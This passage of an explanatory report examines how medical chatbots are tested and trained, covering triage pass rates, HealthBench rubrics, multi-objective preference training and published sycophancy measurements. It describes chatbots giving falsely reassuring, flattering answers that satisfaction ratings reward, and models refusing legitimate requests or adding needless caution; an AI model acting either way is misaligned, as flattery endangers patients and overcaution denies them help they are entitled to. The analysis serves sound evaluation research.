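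### How many cases a gate needs

With a small test, chance decides much of the result. The table shows how likely a chatbot is to give at least 95 safe answers in a test of 100 cases:

| True rate of safe triage | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 96% (A) | 79% |
| 93% | 29% |
| 88% (B) | 2% |

A hundred cases are enough to reject B, but a test of that size would also reject A about one time in five. A developer who keeps testing new versions will also get a pass eventually. If ten versions all have a true rate of 93% and each is tested on a new set of 100 cases, there is a 97% chance that at least one passes.

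A stricter rule is to pass a chatbot only if the result would be unlikely from one whose true rate was 95%. For an 80% chance of passing such a test, at the usual 5% significance level, a chatbot with a true rate of *p* needs about this many cases:

*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.84 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*))) ÷ (*p* − 0.95)]²

Chatbot A, which is right 96% of the time, would need about 2,700 test cases to show that it passes the 95% gate, because its rate is so close to the threshold. A chatbot that is right 98% of the time would need only about 250. Stricter gates require more cases. A run of 59 cases with no unsafe answer is good evidence that the true rate of safe answers is above 95%, but it takes about 3,000 such cases to show that the rate is above 99.9%, which might be a sensible standard for emergencies.

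The cases also have to resemble the questions patients ask. Many developers' tests do not, for good reason. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, for example, explains that the company built its tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases its models were handling badly, so the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Such tests are useful for comparing two versions of a chatbot, but they can't show whether it gives safe advice in 95% of everyday conversations.

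### Finding out what raters notice

The simplest precaution is to report patients' and clinicians' scores separately, as the researchers did in Google's visit-preparation study. It also helps to count the conversations that a patient rated highly but a clinician judged unsafe, since this number can't be worked out from the two averages. Developers should read these conversations first, because training on satisfaction would reward the chatbot for producing them.

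A paired-answer test checks whether raters can detect an error at all. Researchers write two answers to the same question, equally warm, clear and long, but one right and one wrong. Raters then choose the one they prefer. If everybody who spots the error picks the right answer, and everybody else picks at random, then:

share who spot the error = 2 × share who choose the right answer − 1

Developers can test whether patients notice medical errors by showing them two answers, one of which contains an error, and asking which is right. If 60% choose the right answer, only about 20% noticed the error, because half of the other 80% would choose correctly by guessing. Patients might do well on colds and badly on drug interactions, so a developer could run this test on each subject and use patients' preferences only where most raters notice the error.

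Researchers can learn more from this test by also writing a blunt version of each answer. They can then ask raters to choose between a kind, wrong answer and a blunt, right one, as in the example of the man with chest pressure. If raters choose the right answer when both are kind, but the wrong one when the right one is blunt, they can see the error but will overlook it for the sake of tone.

Another test uses scenarios in which the correct answer is unwelcome. The patient wants an antibiotic for a cold, or insists that a pain is muscular, and the researchers record both the chatbot's final advice and how satisfied people are with it. If satisfaction is higher when the chatbot gives in to the patient, training on those ratings would teach it to give in more. The sleep apnoea study tested the advice this way, but its patients were simulated, so it could not measure satisfaction. As with other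 tests of pushback, the test also needs to include some patients who are right.

None of these tests measures what patients do next. A developer could ask them a week later whether they saw a doctor and what the doctor found. But someone in intensive care won't answer a survey, so the developer also needs medical records. The follow-up must also include many people, because if one user in 50 has an urgent problem, following 1,000 users would cover only about 20 urgent cases.

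OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets US users connect their medical records to the chatbot. OpenAI says it does not train its foundation models on connected records or on conversations that use them. This protects patients' privacy, but it means that a diagnosis in those records can't correct what a model learned from an earlier thumbs-up.

### Rubrics written by physicians

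A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular question, with points for each. For the man with chest pressure, it might give 10 points for advising urgent assessment, 5 for asking about breathlessness or sweating, 3 for plain language and 2 for acknowledging his worry. Rubric scores don't depend on whether the patient can spot a mistake. But because the points are added together, an answer that did everything except advise urgent assessment would still get half marks. To use the rubric as a gate, a developer would have to make that criterion compulsory.

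The best-known medical rubrics are in HealthBench, a public test that OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 realistic scenarios and about 48,000 criteria, which OpenAI developed with 262 doctors from 60 countries, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The criteria cover communication, accuracy, completeness, understanding of context and following instructions. A language model, GPT-4.1, marks the answers, and it agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other. The communication scores therefore reflect what doctors, as proxy raters, think patients need.

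OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports recent HealthBench results, scored out of 100. HealthBench Hard consists of difficult conversations, Consensus uses criteria on which several physicians agreed, and Professional is a newer test of tasks for clinicians.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
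| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

OpenAI believes that HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling", where it can no longer reliably separate the leading models, and recommends HealthBench Professional for measuring further progress. That is reasonable for a clinician's assistant, but the Professional version is less useful for measuring how a chatbot handles a frightened patient.

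The scores include a correction for length, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion:

adjusted score = raw score − penalty × (characters − 2,000) ÷ 500

HealthBench's length penalty of 2.99 points changes the ranking. GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model, had a higher raw score than Astra (58.7 against 56.9), but its answers averaged 2,285 characters and Astra's 1,760. After the adjustment for length, Astra led 58.3 to 57.0. Patient ratings could benefit from a similar adjustment, since chatbots' longer answers may account for some of their advantage in empathy.

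*Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) also compares OpenAI's models with physicians, who wrote answers to representative health questions with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other physicians reviewed 3,500 answers by physicians and models, and rated those of GPT-5.5 Instant higher on average. They also found that it missed fewer warning signs and more often asked for context when it needed to. Counting missed warning signs comes closer to measuring false reassurance than a general accuracy score does, so the evidence is useful, but OpenAI both made the model and ran the comparison.

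The company also reports that the proportion of ChatGPT's health answers with a suspected factual error fell by 71% in two months, but it doesn't give the rate before or after. With billions of health messages a week, even one error in 1,000 would mean more than a million errors a week. A check for factual errors may also miss an answer that is accurate but leaves out the reason to see a doctor.

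### Rewarding more than satisfaction

Developers can also change what they reward by using multi-objective preference training, in which a model learns from separate scores for several qualities. Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026) tried this with Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*.

The researchers surveyed 335 people who had had a mental health disorder in the past two years, and 62.7% of them rated empathy as the most important of five qualities in a therapist. Safety was not one of the five, so the researchers added it. They then had GPT-5 simulate 100 of these people and rank five answers to each of 2,379 questions from mental health forums on Reddit. They used the rankings to train five versions of the model, two on empathy alone and three on empathy and safety together.

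To compare the versions, GPT-5 played another 50 of the people and chose between pairs of answers to 600 new questions. The table shows how often each version won, averaged over its contests with the other models:

| Training | Wins on empathy | Wins on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers chosen for empathy | 20.9% | 44.8% |
| Preferences for empathy only | 93.6% | 47.8% |
| Separate empathy and safety models, merged | 52.5% | 58.4% |
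| Empathy and safety, joint-loss method | 70.8% | 62.7% |
| Empathy and safety, MODPO method | 77.6% | 62.6% |

MODPO (multi-objective direct preference optimisation) scored 16 points lower on empathy and about 15 points higher on safety than the version trained only on empathy preferences. These figures are shares of contests won, so 62.6% does not mean that 62.6% of the answers were safe. The empathy-only version also beat the original model on safety overall, so this experiment shows that rewarding empathy alone improves safety less than rewarding both, not that it makes a model more dangerous.

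Beikzadeh and colleagues describe safety as "non-negotiable" and argue that their method prevents a model from gaining on patients' preferences at its expense. The mathematics doesn't support this. In the MODPO version, training aims for:

combined score = 0.5 × empathy score + 0.5 × safety score

Under the weighted average that favoured chatbot B, an answer that is 2 points ahead on empathy and 1 point behind on safety still comes out half a point ahead. Adding more qualities gives safety even less weight. The researchers trained another version on six qualities, including safety. On simulated patients' overall preference, it won 74.1% of contests, compared with 1.1% for the original model, but the two did not differ significantly on safety (52.3% and 46.8%).

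A language model playing a patient made those safety judgements, and patients are poorly placed to judge safety. Six licensed clinicians compared the six-quality version with the original on 100 questions and preferred the six-quality version on every measure, though by less on safety than on empathy. They agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.18 for safety). They didn't assess the versions in the table, so the only evidence for a trade-off between empathy and safety comes from GPT-5's judgements.

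A developer could build a safety gate into training by having clinicians check both answers in a pair before the patient's preference counts. If only one answer is safe, it wins. If both are safe, the patient decides, and if neither is, the developer discards the pair. The correct answer for the man with chest pressure would then win every comparison, even though 57% of the raters in the earlier example preferred the dangerous one. The gate would catch only the errors that clinicians noticed, and the reward model would still have to generalise to answers that no clinician had seen.

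A developer can also reward a chatbot for what patients understand, rather than for whether they liked the answer. Jang, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health*, did this with NoteAid-Chatbot, which explains hospital discharge notes. They first trained a small Llama model on made-up conversations about 8,000 invented notes. The chatbot then discussed another 2,000 notes with a simulated patient, played by GPT-4o-mini. Its reward was the patient's score on a multiple-choice test taken after the conversation.

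The chatbot's answers became shorter and simpler. Their reading level fell from grade 10.8 in the original model to 7.6 after the first stage of training and 7.2 after the second. The researchers then had 13 students play patients. Each spent 15 minutes being taught about a real discharge note by the chatbot, an expert or another student, without knowing which, and then took a test.

| Teacher | Students taught | Average test score |
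|---|---|---|
| Another student | 5 | 65.0% |
| NoteAid-Chatbot | 4 | 71.9% |
| Expert | 4 | 75.0% |

The groups are far too small to support Jang and colleagues' conclusion that the chatbot surpasses non-experts. If each test had eight questions, the chatbot's lead would be about two extra correct answers among four students.

As in other comprehension tests, the answer key comes from the text, so a chatbot that teaches a note containing errors well still gets full marks. The researchers also did not systematically check for things the chatbot made up. For a chatbot that gives advice, the answer key would have to come from the patient's case. If the man with chest pressure were asked "What should you do now?", the right answer would be "get urgent medical help", whatever the chatbot had told him.

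### What developers publish about sycophancy

OpenAI's June account of its health tests does not mention sycophancy. The system card for GPT-6 Astra describes more closely related tests, which simulate conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm with a difficult user who responds to what the model writes. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas.

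The measure is the proportion of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's safety policies. Scoring messages individually can make long conversations look safer than they are. If 98% of messages are safe and failures are independent, a conversation with 20 replies has only a 67% chance of being safe throughout (0.98²⁰). Failures probably cluster in a few conversations, so the true figure would be higher. But a patient needs to know about the worst reply, so a count of safe conversations would be more useful.

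In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic measured sycophancy in real conversations where people asked Claude for advice about their lives. Health and wellness was the largest group, at 27% of these conversations. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. It detected sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Anthropic used the findings in training Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview.

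These numbers imply that the rate for health is at most about 22%. Relationships made up 12% of conversations and account for about 3 of the 9 percentage points, and the 22% assumes that health accounts for all the rest (6 ÷ 27). The true rate is probably much lower, since other subjects must have contributed and Anthropic named only spirituality and relationships as exceptions. Even a low rate would need a breakdown by severity, because agreeing that chest pain is harmless matters more than praising a poor exercise plan.

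### The costs of caution

Extra caution burdens patients who were never in danger. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 users, 200 need urgent care. A developer makes the chatbot more cautious, so that it recognises 98% of the urgent cases instead of 90%, but it also sends 20% of everyone else to hospital instead of 10%. The change catches 16 more urgent cases and causes 980 needless trips, about 61 for each extra case caught. Many people would accept that for heart attacks. But false alarms also frighten patients, and those who have had several may ignore the next warning.

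A chatbot trained to avoid false reassurance can also become less helpful or less pleasant. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, except for "wet blanket" responses. In cybersecurity tests, Sonnet 5 also refused malicious requests more reliably but turned down more legitimate ones. A medical chatbot that did the same might refuse to explain a normal blood test. This trade-off is not inevitable, since OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than earlier models while refusing fewer harmless ones and adding fewer unnecessary caveats.

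Rewarding only what can be tested may make a chatbot colder. Jang and colleagues noticed that some of NoteAid-Chatbot's conversational skills got worse as it learned to raise test scores. It still scored well for responding to emotions, but the researchers divided these scores by a measure of length, which favours short replies.

Clinicians' time is also expensive: Beikzadeh and colleagues paid theirs $300 an hour. At that rate, it would cost about $135,000 for two clinicians to spend five minutes each on each of the 2,700 cases needed to show that chatbot A passes a 95% gate. A major update would require a new test.

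Some patients may also leave a chatbot that tells them what they don't want to hear. In the experiments on personal conflicts, people were more willing to return to an AI that took their side. Suppose 1,000 patients have an urgent problem, and chatbots A and B warn them at the same rates as in the triage test, so A warns 960 and B warns 880. If everyone B warns follows its advice because they like it, A does worse than B if more than 80 of the people it warned, about 8%, close the chat and do nothing. A developer who has chosen A therefore still has good reason to make its warnings kinder and to count how many patients act on them.
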